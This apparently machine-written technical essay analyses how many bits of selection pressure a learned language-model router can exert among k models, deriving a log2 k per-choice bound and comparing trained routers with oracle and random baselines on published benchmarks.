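# How much selection pressure a learned language model router can exert

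## What a model router chooses and what a bit of selection measures

A language model router reads a query and decides which of several models will answer it. Companies charge very different prices for access to their models, and a cheap model often handles routine requests as well as an expensive one. Routers exist mainly to exploit that price difference. *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026), a survey of routing methods, describes the usual aim as finding the most cost-effective model for each query. The models a router can choose from form its pool, and k is the number of models in the pool. A router is learned if its developers fitted its rule to data instead of writing the rule by hand.

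Choosing repeatedly by the same criterion exerts selection pressure, which makes results that meet the criterion more common than they would be by chance. Animal breeding and neural network training both work this way. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, pay attention to selection because selecting hard for a measurable stand-in for the real goal can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. A router also exerts selection pressure, and calculating how much is fairly simple.

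### One query and eight models

Suppose a user asks for a database command that lists every customer who ordered in March but not in April, and eight models are available to answer. The router takes the text of the request as input. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that a router may also use facts about the models, such as price, speed and specialisation. The router then outputs the name of one model. It writes no part of the answer, so it can influence what the user reads only by choosing one of the eight models.

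Most learned routers choose that name by scoring the candidates. In the design that *LLM Router* (2026) describes, one language model processes the query, and a small network uses that model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each candidate will answer correctly. The system then estimates each candidate's cost from the length of the query and the median length of that candidate's answers in the training data. It combines the two estimates into a score and picks the candidate with the highest score. A common formula, which Varangot-Reille and colleagues give in general form, is the estimated quality minus λ times the estimated cost, where λ is a weight that the operator sets.

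Suppose the cheapest model has a 62% chance of getting the database command right and costs 0.1 cents, a mid-priced one has an 88% chance and costs 1 cent, and the most expensive has a 91% chance and costs 4 cents. If λ takes 0.05 off the score for each cent, the formula gives them scores of 0.615, 0.83 and 0.71, so the router picks the mid-priced model. If the operator doesn't care about saving money and sets λ to zero, the router picks the most expensive of the same three models for the same query.

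Developers train routers to predict several different things. The cleanest is correctness. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) labels every pairing of query and model 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. Many requests have no answer key, so developers often use human preference for those instead. RouteLLM, a router that chooses between one strong and one weak model, learned from people's votes on pairs of answers, as Moslem and Kelleher recount. It estimates the chance that the strong model's answer would win. Developers also account for price, delay or energy use. A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for what the designers want. Human preference is an obvious example, since people can prefer a wrong answer that reads well.

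### When the router chooses

In the database example, the router chooses a model before any model generates text. This arrangement is the most common and uses the least compute, because only one model runs.

A cascade instead tries models in order, usually from cheap to expensive, and stops when an answer passes a check. FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind, has a fixed list of models and a small scoring network that rates each answer. If the rating clears a threshold, the user gets that answer; otherwise, the system tries the next model on the list. The decision to stop or continue therefore uses an actual answer, which a router choosing in advance does not have. A system can go further and collect replies from all eight models before keeping the best one, but Varangot-Reille and colleagues do not count this as routing because it puts performance ahead of cost.

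The system can also choose a model at each step of a single task, which is called step routing. Router-R1 is itself a language model that alternates between reasoning about the problem and calling other models for help, and Moslem and Kelleher report that it makes at most four calls per query. Four choices among eight models allow 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 different sequences, compared with eight for a single choice, so any count of selection must be reported with the number of choices it covers.

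### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The practice of counting selection in bits owes much to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. The post proposes a measure of how strongly a process steers the world towards preferred outcomes. It starts with a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. The number of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one the process reached, divided by the total number of outcomes, gives the size of the target. The optimization power in bits is log2 of the reciprocal of that fraction.

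Suppose the user, shown all eight models' answers to the database question, would rank them without ties. Picking the best answer counts as log2 8, or 3 bits, because only one eighth of the answers are that good. Picking the second-best counts as log2(8/2), or 2 bits, and picking the fifth-best counts as about 0.7 bits. Picking the worst counts as 0 bits, because every answer in the pool is at least as good.

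The same choice can count as a different number of bits if only the user's preferences change. If the user cares only whether the command returns the right customers, and four of the eight models write one that does, the router's choice counts as 1 bit of selection, because half the pool would have satisfied the user. The router still picks the same model and delivers the same text. The number of bits therefore depends on both the choice and a ranking, which somebody has to supply.

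Measuring selection in bits also requires a baseline. Yudkowsky described his number as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization", which presupposes a view about what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) builds this into the definition by using the default probability of doing at least as well instead of counting outcomes. If the operator would otherwise have sent every request to one flagship model that gets such commands right nine times in ten, a correct answer counts as only log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. One commenter on the post thought that finding the right default was the entire problem. Routing is an easier case than most, because the list of options is finite and we can at least define a blind choice from it. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline from here on is uniformly random routing,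 in which each of the k models gets the query with probability 1/k.

The bit count can still mislead. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that it depends more on the size of the problem space than on anything else, and the complaint applies to routers too. If a pool of eight models gains eight more that never give the best answer, picking the best answer counts as 4 bits of selection instead of 3, even though the user gets the same answer as before.

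The main objection is that the measure does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare two cases in which a process reaches the second-best of three outcomes. In one, the second-best is almost as good as the best and far above the worst; in the other, it is barely better than the worst. Both score log2(3/2), about 0.58 bits, although most people would say that the process achieved more in the first. Weighting outcomes by utility, a numerical score for how good each one is, could capture the difference, but utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural zero or unit, so a measure that changes with the choice of either means little. They tried measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome. The result then depended on how bad the worst outcome on the list was, even if it had no chance of happening, and they left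 the problem unsolved.

### Probability ratio, entropy and KL divergence

Yudkowsky's number measures a single result. Routers succeed on some queries and fail on others, so comparing probabilities is usually more convenient. Suppose random routing gives a correct database command half the time and a particular router gives one three quarters of the time. The probability ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.5, or 1.5. Bits of selection are log2 of that ratio, here about 0.58. Each doubling of an outcome's probability adds one bit, so 3 bits is a factor of 8. The two measures agree when the router makes the outcome certain, because the ratio is then 1 divided by the baseline probability, as in Yudkowsky's calculation.

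Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an efficient guesser would need to identify the option chosen. If a router sends half of a day's traffic to one of eight models, an eighth to each of four others, and none to the remaining three, the guesser asks about the popular model first and is finished half the time. Otherwise, the guesser needs two more questions. The entropy is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits for traffic split evenly over all eight models.

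Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the new distribution, of log2 of the ratio between each option's new probability and its old one. In the example, the popular model went from an eighth of the traffic to a half, a ratio of 4, so it contributes 2 bits on half the queries. The four models that stayed at an eighth add nothing, and neither do the three unused models. The divergence from random routing is therefore 1 bit. That figure describes the day's traffic as a whole. On any single query, a router that picks its model with certainty is 3 bits from random choice, and the difference between the two figures matters when considering many queries. The same calculation also works for the distribution of answers.

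### Why a small number might or might not matter

One choice among k models is worth at most log2 k bits however the router works, because random routing already picks each model with probability 1/k and no rule can raise that probability above 1. The limit is 3 bits for eight models and only about 10 for a thousand. But a router behind a popular service, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, makes this choice millions of times. One can count those choices query by query, or treat the routing policy, the whole rule from queries to models, as a single object that training selected once. The two counts can lead to quite different conclusions about how much the same router matters. Yudkowsky touched on a similar ambiguity with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He wrote that its programmers had to do the work of optimizing the machine only once, while the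 machine itself had to optimize each game separately.

A router's choices can be far from random even when they don't improve accuracy. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings and found none that beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Some fell more than 10 percentage points short. The researchers then built a router that sent harder queries to the stronger model, and it also did no better than the random choice, because routing can add little to a good pair of models. These results support the view that routers are too weak to worry about, but the baseline is demanding. It mixes two models picked for their value, while uniformly random routing would draw on every model in the pool. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the routers sent nearly all the queries from any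 one source to a single model, which is a strong and systematic preference.

Others would reply that small choices accumulate, as they do in evolution. Yudkowsky (2007), *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also measured natural selection in bits. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits, the same as one choice among eight models. He put the figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation, and over enough generations that has been sufficient to produce eyes and brains. Yudkowsky also calculated in the post that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. He withdrew that calculation after his own simulation failed to support it, but he kept the general idea of a few bits per generation.

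The comparison also gives a reason not to simply multiply 3 bits by a million queries. Yudkowsky's limit applies to the gene pool as a whole, however many organisms live and die in a generation, and the bits accumulate only because genes carry the result of one round of selection into the next. A router with a fixed rule carries nothing over from one user's question to another's. Moslem and Kelleher describe several routers that do update on user feedback, including one that treats a resubmitted question as a sign of dissatisfaction. Whether bits can accumulate across queries depends largely on whether the router has some such way of updating.

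One can also argue that bits are the wrong unit. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that picking one of N trained models conveys at most log2 N bits about which answers are correct, provided that training used no such information. They add that this does not limit how much better the pick can be, since "one bit can choose between a perfect and a poor candidate". In one experiment, they took a model that scored 13.5% on arithmetic problems and trained it in sixteen separate runs, with rewards assigned by coin toss. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but the best run finished at 80%, and picking it out of the sixteen takes 4 bits. Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example in 2008, in which a single switch, and so one bit, decides whether the world is saved or destroyed.

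Mao and colleagues chose among training runs rather than routing queries, but the same arithmetic applies. Using three bits to choose among eight nearly identical models changes almost nothing, but the same three bits may matter a great deal if one of the eight gives dangerous advice. The bit count still limits how much more often a router can produce a given answer than random routing would. If random routing would produce a particular bad answer once in a million queries, no rule for choosing among the same eight models, however its developers trained it, can produce that answer more than eight times in a million.

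## Why one choice among k models is worth at most log2 k bits

The log2 k limit follows from a short calculation with averages. It holds for any router, however well trained, and for any outcome, including those nobody has thought to measure.

### The derivation

A router chooses one of k models to answer a query. Let E be any event that could follow from the answer, such as the user getting a working database command, or losing a week's data by running a faulty one. For each model i from 1 to k, let eᵢ be the probability of E if that model answers, and let rᵢ be the probability that the router picks it. The rᵢ add up to 1. Most routers put all the probability on one model, but the argument also covers routers that pick partly at random.

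With the router in charge, the probability of E is a weighted average:

r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₖeₖ

No weight is larger than 1, so changing every weight to 1 cannot make the sum smaller. The router's probability of E is therefore at most:

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

Uniformly random routing gives each model a weight of 1/k, so its probability of E is this second sum divided by k. The router can therefore make E at most k times as likely as random routing does, a gain of at most log2 k bits per query. The bound also holds when E is the event that the answer is one particular text. The router's outputs are a weighted mix of the k models' outputs, and no text is more than k times as likely in that mix as in an even one.

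A router reaches the full factor of k only if a single model can produce E and the router always picks that model. Suppose one of eight models recommends a software library 8% of the time and the other seven never do. Random routing recommends the library 1% of the time, and a router that always picks that one model recommends it eight times as often, a gain of 3 bits. If all eight models recommend the library 5% of the time, every router does too. If random routing gives a correct answer half the time, a router can at most double that rate, a gain of 1 bit, because a probability can't exceed 1.

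The bound holds however much the router can observe. If the router uses the user's whole history as well as the query, the calculation applies separately to each combination of query and history, and a factor of at most k in every case is still at most k on average. The argument assumes that each model's probability of leading to E doesn't depend on how the model was picked. That assumption would fail if, for example, users trusted an answer more because an "intelligent router" had chosen the model.

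The limit applies only to making events more likely. A router can reduce the probability of an event to zero if some model in the pool never causes it. Suppose one model in eight always warns that a command will delete data and the others never do. A router that avoids this model removes the warning, yet this amounts to only 0.19 bits, because the probability of getting no warning rises from 7/8 under uniform random choice to 1.

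The derivation is simple, and the closest published argument is about copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. They compared the model with a "safe" one that never had access to the work in question. If the model is at most 2^b times as likely as the safe model to produce any single output, then any event is also at most 2^b times as likely, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. For a router, random routing takes the place of the safe model and b is log2 k.

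### The average over outcomes

The factor of k describes the outcome that the router favours most, whereas KL divergence averages over outcomes. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) note in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence of any distribution over k options from the uniform one is log2 k minus its entropy. They also prove that putting two distributions through the same process never increases the divergence between them. Here the process is the chosen model writing an answer, plus whatever that answer causes. So the divergence of the router's answers from those of random routing is at most log2 k minus the entropy of the router's choice.

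Suppose a router picks one of eight models with 90% probability and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven. The entropy of that choice is about 0.75 bits, so the average limit is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits. The router picks its most likely model 7.2 times as often as uniform random routing would, so the limit for a single outcome is log2 7.2, or about 2.85 bits. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the average limit never exceeds the limit for a single outcome.

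An average can also hide a large effect on a single query. Suppose a router picks at random on 99 queries out of 100 and always picks the same model on the hundredth. Its divergence averages 0.03 bits per query, yet on the hundredth query it can still make an outcome eight times as likely. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem. Their guarantee based on KL divergence requires the log-ratio to stay close to its average, with an extra allowance for cases where it doesn't. The worst-case figure is therefore the better one to use when rare outcomes matter.

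### Overlap between models

A router that chooses among eight copies of the same model adds 0 bits of selection, because every e in the derivation is equal and the weights have no effect. Real pools lie somewhere between that case and eight models with nothing in common.

Suppose eight models answer a yes-or-no question about a contract. Seven of them say no 10% of the time, and the eighth says no half the time. With random routing, the answer is no 15% of the time. A router that always picks the eighth model raises this to 50%, a factor of 3.3, or about 1.7 bits. The KL divergence of its answers from those of random routing is 0.49 bits, while the divergence of its choice of model from a random choice is 3 bits. If the router always picks one of the other seven, the divergence of its answers is less than 0.02 bits.

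*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) defines overlap as the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any of the models gives each output. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. The average limit is then at most (1 − overlap) × log2 k bits, because the overlap is the share of probability common to all the models, which routing cannot affect. For eight models with an overlap of 0.6, this is at most 1.2 bits. The worst-case factor of eight still applies to any output outside the common part.

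The overlap between models depends on how finely one describes their output. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models may overlap very little on long answers, while for binary decisions overlap is just agreement. Two models may never write the same 500-word essay, even if all their essays give the same advice. Choosing one of eight such models shifts the distribution over exact texts by nearly 3 bits but leaves the distribution over advice unchanged. A measure of selection therefore needs to specify the outcome being measured, which for most purposes should not be the exact wording.

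If the outcome is a correct answer, the overlap that matters most is in the models' failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), an analysis of 67 models, uses β for the share of queries on which every model in a pool fails. No router can be right more than 1 − β of the time, because every choice is wrong on those queries. The paper also finds that the strongest models increasingly fail together. Developers usually judge the diversity of a pool by how strongly pairs of models' errors correlate, but the paper argues that β cannot be determined from these correlations.

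Suppose queries come in four equally common kinds, A to D, and each of three models fails on two kinds. In the first pool, the models fail on A and B, A and C, and A and D. All three fail on A, so a perfect router gets 75% right. In the second pool, they fail on A and B, A and C, and B and C. At least one model succeeds on each kind, so a perfect router gets everything right. In both pools, random routing scores 50% and every pair of models has uncorrelated errors, but a perfect router is worth 0.58 bits in the first pool and 1 bit in the second. Both are below the 1.58 bits that three models allow.

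### Other baselines

The factor of k arises because random routing picks each model with probability 1/k. With a different baseline, the limit is the largest ratio, across the models, of the router's probability of picking a model to the baseline's. Suppose an operator with two models sends 99% of queries to a general one and a random 1% to a specialist. A router that always picks the specialist can make an outcome up to 100 times as likely, which is log2 100 or about 6.6 bits. A router that always picks the general model is limited to 0.015 bits. If the baseline were a coin toss between the two models, the limit would be 1 bit for either router.

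Uniformly random routing gives the lowest ceiling of any baseline, because an uneven baseline must give some model a probability below 1/k. That makes log2 k a somewhat flattering number for the router. It applies to how much the choosing adds once the pool exists. People often want to know how much difference the whole system makes, and that requires another baseline.

If the baseline never uses some model, the limit disappears. Van Erven and Harremoës treat the worst-case divergence as infinite when something has a positive probability under one distribution and none under the other. Suppose an operator who used to send every query to one flagship model adds a second model. The flagship leaks a customer's address once in a million queries, and the second model does so once in ten. A router that always picks the second model multiplies the leaks by 100,000, or 16.6 bits, with only two models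 in the pool. Most of those bits come from the people who added the second model, since a coin toss between the two would already cause half as many leaks as the router. The limit also disappears if the baseline is a world in which the company offers no language model.

Vyas and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as a matter of judgement, separate from how many bits of divergence are acceptable. Kalai and colleagues chose a much stricter baseline for safety. Their algorithm routes uniformly at random to one of the k models and draws a candidate answer from it. It then calculates each model's probability of writing that answer, and accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. After R rejected candidates, it returns nothing. Any harmful outcome is then at most R times as likely as it is on average among the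 s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. An ordinary router cannot give this guarantee for any R, because it passes on whatever the chosen model writes, which the safest models might never write.

### Constant preference and query-dependent information

A router that sends every query to the same model uses the whole per-query limit, and so can a router that chooses based on the query and spreads its choices evenly across the models. The average divergence of a router's choices from random routing is exactly the sum of two parts, which distinguish these cases. The first is the router's constant preference, which is log2 k minus the entropy of its overall traffic. The second is query-dependent information, the mutual information between query and chosen model, which measures how much knowing the query reduces uncertainty about which model the router chooses. It equals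 the entropy of the overall traffic minus the average entropy that remains once the query is known.

For a pool of eight, the two parts come out as follows, in bits per query:

| Router | Constant preference | Query-dependent information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the same model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives each model an eighth of the queries, by a fixed rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
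| Gives one model half of the queries and four others an eighth each, by a fixed rule | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Draws at random with those same unequal shares, ignoring the query | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth router sends each model as many queries as the fifth does, so an operator who saw only these counts could not tell the two routers apart. The operator would need to check whether similar queries tend to go to the same model.

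Query-dependent information need not be useful. A router that counted the letters in a query and used the remainder after dividing by eight to choose a model could score close to 3 bits without improving anything. A constant preference can be an excellent policy if one model is better than the rest at everything. The distinction matters because only query-dependent information lets a router treat users differently according to what they ask. People can discover a constant preference from the totals, and they could get the same effect by removing the router and keeping one model.

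A trained router can end up with only a constant preference. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested routers meant to send each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully, and held back whole categories of harmful request from training. In 82% to 91% of the pool comparisons, the router sent all the unfamiliar requests to a single model, the one a developer would have picked from the training data without a router. On those requests it used the full log2 k bits, but none of them depended on the request. To check for this, Bhatti and Vaddina shuffle each model's predicted scores among the requests, so that the router has the same scores but they are no longer related to the request it is routing. Any advantage that remains after the shuffle cannot come from reading the request.

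Developers already measure related quantities. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on an open-source routing system, calculates the mutual information between each signal extracted from a request and the model selected, and suggests switching off signals that have almost none. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) applies the same split inside a single mixture-of-experts model, where a small router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. It treats high mutual information between input and subnetwork as the goal of training, which means using all the subnetworks overall while choosing decisively on each input.

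*RouterEval* (2025), a benchmark for routers, uses entropy to detect routers that always choose the same model, but it measures the wrong entropy. Its formula calculates the entropy of the router's probabilities on each test query and then averages over queries. A router that always picks one model with certainty scores zero, but so does a router that confidently splits the queries evenly among eight models. The entropy of the overall distribution of queries across models would distinguish the two.

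### The password objection

Small amounts of information can have huge effects, which seems to threaten any limit of a few bits. Alignment researchers have discussed a more precise question, which is whether observing one more bit about its surroundings lets a system exert at most one more bit of control over them. This limit holds in simple cases. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines whether a light switch works normally or in reverse. Seeing the coin increases a person's control over the light from zero bits to 1 bit.

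A counterexample with a password shows that the rule fails in general. A machine takes a 50-bit password and a million-bit message, and stores the message if the password is right and a row of zeros if it is wrong. A sender without the password has one chance in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion, of getting the message stored, and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who learns the 50 bits of the password controls a million bits.

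This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, though it appears to, because the theorem covers only reductions in entropy. They prove that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best controller could without looking. Reducing entropy means making the result more predictable. The password machine is already predictable for a sender without the password, since it nearly always stores zeros, and having the password lets the sender choose which of a vast number of results to get.

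The per-query limit still holds in the counterexample because it depends only on how many options the router has, not on what the router observes. Suppose the router chooses among eight models, each of which always enters its own fixed guess into the password machine. Random routing opens the machine once in 2^50 attempts on average. A router that can see the correct password will pick the right model whenever there is one, but one of the eight guesses is right only eight times in 2^50, so this router is exactly eight times as likely to open the machine as random routing. The sender in the original example could choose among 2^1,000,050 inputs because it could enter any password and any message, whereas the router can choose only among eight fixed guesses.

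Suppose instead that one of the eight models has a machine's password. A router that always picks that model gets in every time, which is a large effect in practice, but random routing would get in one time in eight. The dangerous ability was in the pool before the router chose anything, and the router still multiplies the chance of getting in by eight, whatever the machine does once someone has access.

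A router can exert much more selection pressure when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose a 48-bit password is split into sixteen groups of 3 bits, and each of eight models always supplies a different one of the eight possible groups. If the router can see the password, it can spell it out by picking the right model for each group. Random routing would succeed about once in 281 trillion attempts. Each choice is within its limit of 3 bits, but the sixteen together are worth 48 bits and unlock the machine. No gain is visible until the last choice, because the machine is still locked after fifteen correct ones, and a random sixteenth would unlock it only one time in eight. Kalai and colleagues similarly warn that their own guarantee holds for each prompt separately, but information can leak cumulatively over repeated calls.

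### Routers that set more than the model

The k in log2 k counts every option the router can choose between, and some routers choose more than a model. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Router*, built one that also sets the length of the answer. They noticed that ordinary routers reject powerful models as too expensive, although a powerful model giving a short answer can beat a weak model at the same price. Their router predicts the quality of each model's answer at several lengths, subtracts a weighted cost, and picks the model and length with the highest result. It then instructs the chosen model to stay within that length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

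The pool had 15 models and 16 length settings, including a default and lengths from 10 to 4,000 tokens. Choosing among the 240 pairs raises the limit from 3.9 bits to 7.9. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the router matched the quality of earlier routers at a fifth to a quarter of the cost. Other systems they review choose a reasoning strategy along with the model, or decide how many answers to sample from it.

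However, many of the 240 options are nearly the same. The router's cost efficiency was close to its best with six to eight length settings instead of sixteen. Small models also often ignored the length instruction. With a limit of 10 tokens, models with fewer than 4 billion parameters complied only 3% to 21% of the time, so limits of 10 and 20 may well produce similar answers from them. A setting that doesn't change what the models write increases log2 k without giving the router more influence.

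Reasoning effort shows more clearly that log2 k can overstate a router's influence when many options are nearly identical. Some models work through a problem in hidden text before answering, and their developers let customers cap the length of that text. Xue and colleagues extended their router to set this cap as well, and report that Anthropic's version runs from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. If every whole number in that range counted as a separate option, one model would offer a router nearly 17 bits, more than a pool of 100,000 models. Most of those bits would have almost no effect, because caps of 40,000 and 40,001 tokens give practically the same answers.

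Extra settings also change the baseline. Seven of the sixteen lengths in R2-Router's list allow 100 tokens or fewer, so a uniformly random choice among the 240 pairs would cut many difficult answers short. That baseline is easier to beat than a random choice among 15 models at their default length. Against the default-length baseline, though, the router can make some responses more than 240 times as likely. A ten-token reply to a hard legal question might almost never occur at the default length, and a router that can set the length could make it thousands of times as likely.

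The limit rules out almost nothing once the router has enough options. For example, if a router could write its own 20-token instruction to the chosen model, using a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the instruction alone would allow about 332 bits of selection.

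## How much of that limit trained routers use

Researchers who train routers to get correct answers compare them with an oracle router, which always picks a model that will answer the query correctly if there is one. No trained router comes close to matching it. Trained routers comfortably beat random routing, but mostly by favouring a strong model, and in the benchmarks below the whole improvement amounts to less than 1 bit.

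### Why reading the query is not enough

Suppose two models each get half of a certain kind of trivia question right, and nothing in the question indicates which model will know the answer. If their successes are independent, at least one model is right 75% of the time, so that is the oracle's score. A router that sees only the question scores 50% whichever model it picks, and more training would not help.

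Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove the general ordering. They call whatever the router can observe before choosing its signal, which might be the text of the query or just a topic label. The best possible policy looks at the signal z and picks the model with the highest chance of being correct given z. Its accuracy lies between that of the best fixed model and that of the oracle:

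maxᵢ P(i correct) ≤ average over z of maxᵢ P(i correct | z) ≤ P(at least one model correct)

The policy can't do worse than the best fixed model because it could always pick that model. It can't beat the oracle because no choice succeeds when every model fails. It does no better than the fixed model if the same model is most likely to succeed for every z, as in the trivia example. It matches the oracle only if the signal always points to a model that succeeds whenever any model does.

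A trained router can score at most the middle value, and it may do worse than the best fixed model. A low score may mean that the query contains little information about which model will succeed, or that the router failed to learn to use the information that was there. Shihab and colleagues point out that testing any number of routers cannot distinguish between these explanations, since a better learning method might have found more information.

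Lucky guesses also raise the oracle's score. If eight models guess at random on questions with four options, each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right 90% of the time. The oracle would then score 65 points higher than any single model, but no real router could achieve any of that improvement.

### The distance to the oracle

Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of 200 to 300 questions. The oracle beat the best fixed model by 9.7 points on science questions and by 30.7 points on general knowledge, with commonsense and arithmetic in between. The best router that used only the query recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of this gap, depending on the set. Averaged over the four sets, random routing scored 48.4%, the best fixed model 69.9%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 92.0%.

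These samples are small, and picking the best of eight models on the same questions used to measure the gap invalidates the usual confidence intervals. After correcting for this, Shihab and colleagues could certify a gap of at least 1.6 points on science and 18.1 on general knowledge, so the oracle's advantage is real even if its size is uncertain. They could not certify that routing beats the best fixed model. They tested eleven policies, eight of which each always pick one model. For the best policy, the interval for the gain starts at zero on every question set and ends between 12 and 21 points, so the test was too small to rule out a large gain.

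*The Routing Plateau* reports a larger test of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with pools of 9 to 112 models. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Even the best pairings of a routing method with an encoder, which turns the query into numbers, scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the leading methods was k-nearest neighbours, which finds similar queries in the training data and uses the models' results on them.

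The researchers then tried to get past this ceiling with better training. They increased the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it. These changes improved eight routers by 1.24 points on average and left them about 13 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method matched their average using the extra data and larger encoder without fine-tuning.

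The routers seem to have learned mainly which models are strong in general. On hard queries, which few models answer correctly, they chose much the same models as on other queries, although the models that succeeded were spread more evenly across the pool. Hard queries made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

On one benchmark, little of the gap comes from luck that varies from run to run. When the researchers ran the models ten times and took the majority result, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and 93% of the gap remained. This check doesn't rule out lucky guesses that repeat, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still pick the same option every time.

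The measured gap between models also depends on how answers are scored. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, compared the smallest and largest of four models. On general-knowledge questions, the largest scored 15.9 points higher with an AI judge and 28.9 points higher with the answer key. On medical questions, the gap was larger with the judge, at 50.7 points, than with the key, at 40.4. Length limits had also cut off more than half of the answers in both sets.

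### Where the gain over random routing comes from

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, measured the average accuracy of random routing, fixed choices and trained routers on the same questions. They used one pool of 20 small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and another of 13 flagship models. The table gives the bits of selection that each result is worth over random routing:

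| Way of choosing | Small models | Bits | Flagship models | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | 48.79% | 0 | 53.45% | 0 |
| Best single model | 68.01% | 0.48 | 65.96% | 0.30 |
| Best router | 71.94% | 0.56 | 68.58% | 0.36 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% | 0.58 | 69.16% | 0.37 |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 0.91 | 85.66% | 0.68 |

With the small models, the best router gained 23.15 points over random routing. Always using the best single model would have gained 19.22 of those, or 83%. The share is also 83% for the flagship models. Li and colleagues picked the best single model after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates its score, but most of the gain clearly comes from always using one model.

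The per-query limit for 20 models is 4.32 bits, but even the oracle exerts less than 1 bit of selection pressure. Random routing is already right so often that a perfect score would amount to only 1.04 bits.

Avengers, the best router with the small models, is simple. It groups similar training queries into 64 clusters and sends each cluster to the models that did best on it. It scores 1.16 points below what giving each dataset its best model, chosen in hindsight, would achieve. Li and colleagues suggest that routers gain mostly from recognising broad kinds of task, such as maths or coding, rather than from judging individual queries.

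Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this idea with 14 models and 294 questions. The questions cover seven types of task, including maths, coding and calling software tools, and each appears in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, so routing could gain at most 29. A fixed table with one model for each task type got 266, recovering 21 of the 29. Choosing separately for each language recovered 2 more, which left only 6 for a router that judges individual queries.

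However, 5.37% of the 4,116 model-question pairs switched between right and wrong across the two runs, even though the settings were identical. Lee considers 6 questions out of 294 too few to distinguish from this noise. Even the best single model is uncertain, as five different models ranked first across ten reasonable ways of scoring.

Lee also chose the models in the table using the same 294 questions that measured its success, and warns that the results may not carry over to new questions. Luck could account for much of the gain. If all 14 models had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly and made their errors independently, picking the best model for each task type, on 42 questions apiece, would still appear to beat the best single model by about 18 questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which leaves less room for luck, but some of the 21 recovered questions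 may well be due to it.

The results from Li and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because their routers were trained on 70% of the queries and tested on the other 30%. Another weakness of both studies is that their queries fall into neater groups than real users' queries do. Each of Lee's task types comes from a single source, so a router that seems to recognise the task may only be recognising the style of one dataset.

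### Routing collapse

A router with many models to choose from may still send nearly every query to one. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) found that as users allow a larger budget, existing routers increasingly choose the most capable and expensive model, even for queries that a cheaper one would have answered well. Lai and Ye call this routing collapse.

Lai and Ye blame a mismatch between what routers learn and how they choose. Training rewards a good estimate of each model's quality, but the choice depends only on which estimate is highest. Suppose an expensive model is right on 90% of queries and a cheap one on 85%. A router that distinguishes poorly between queries will estimate close to 90% and 85% every time. Those are good estimates, but they always rank the expensive model first. Unless cost counts for enough to reverse that order, the expensive model gets every query,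 including those the cheap model would have got right.

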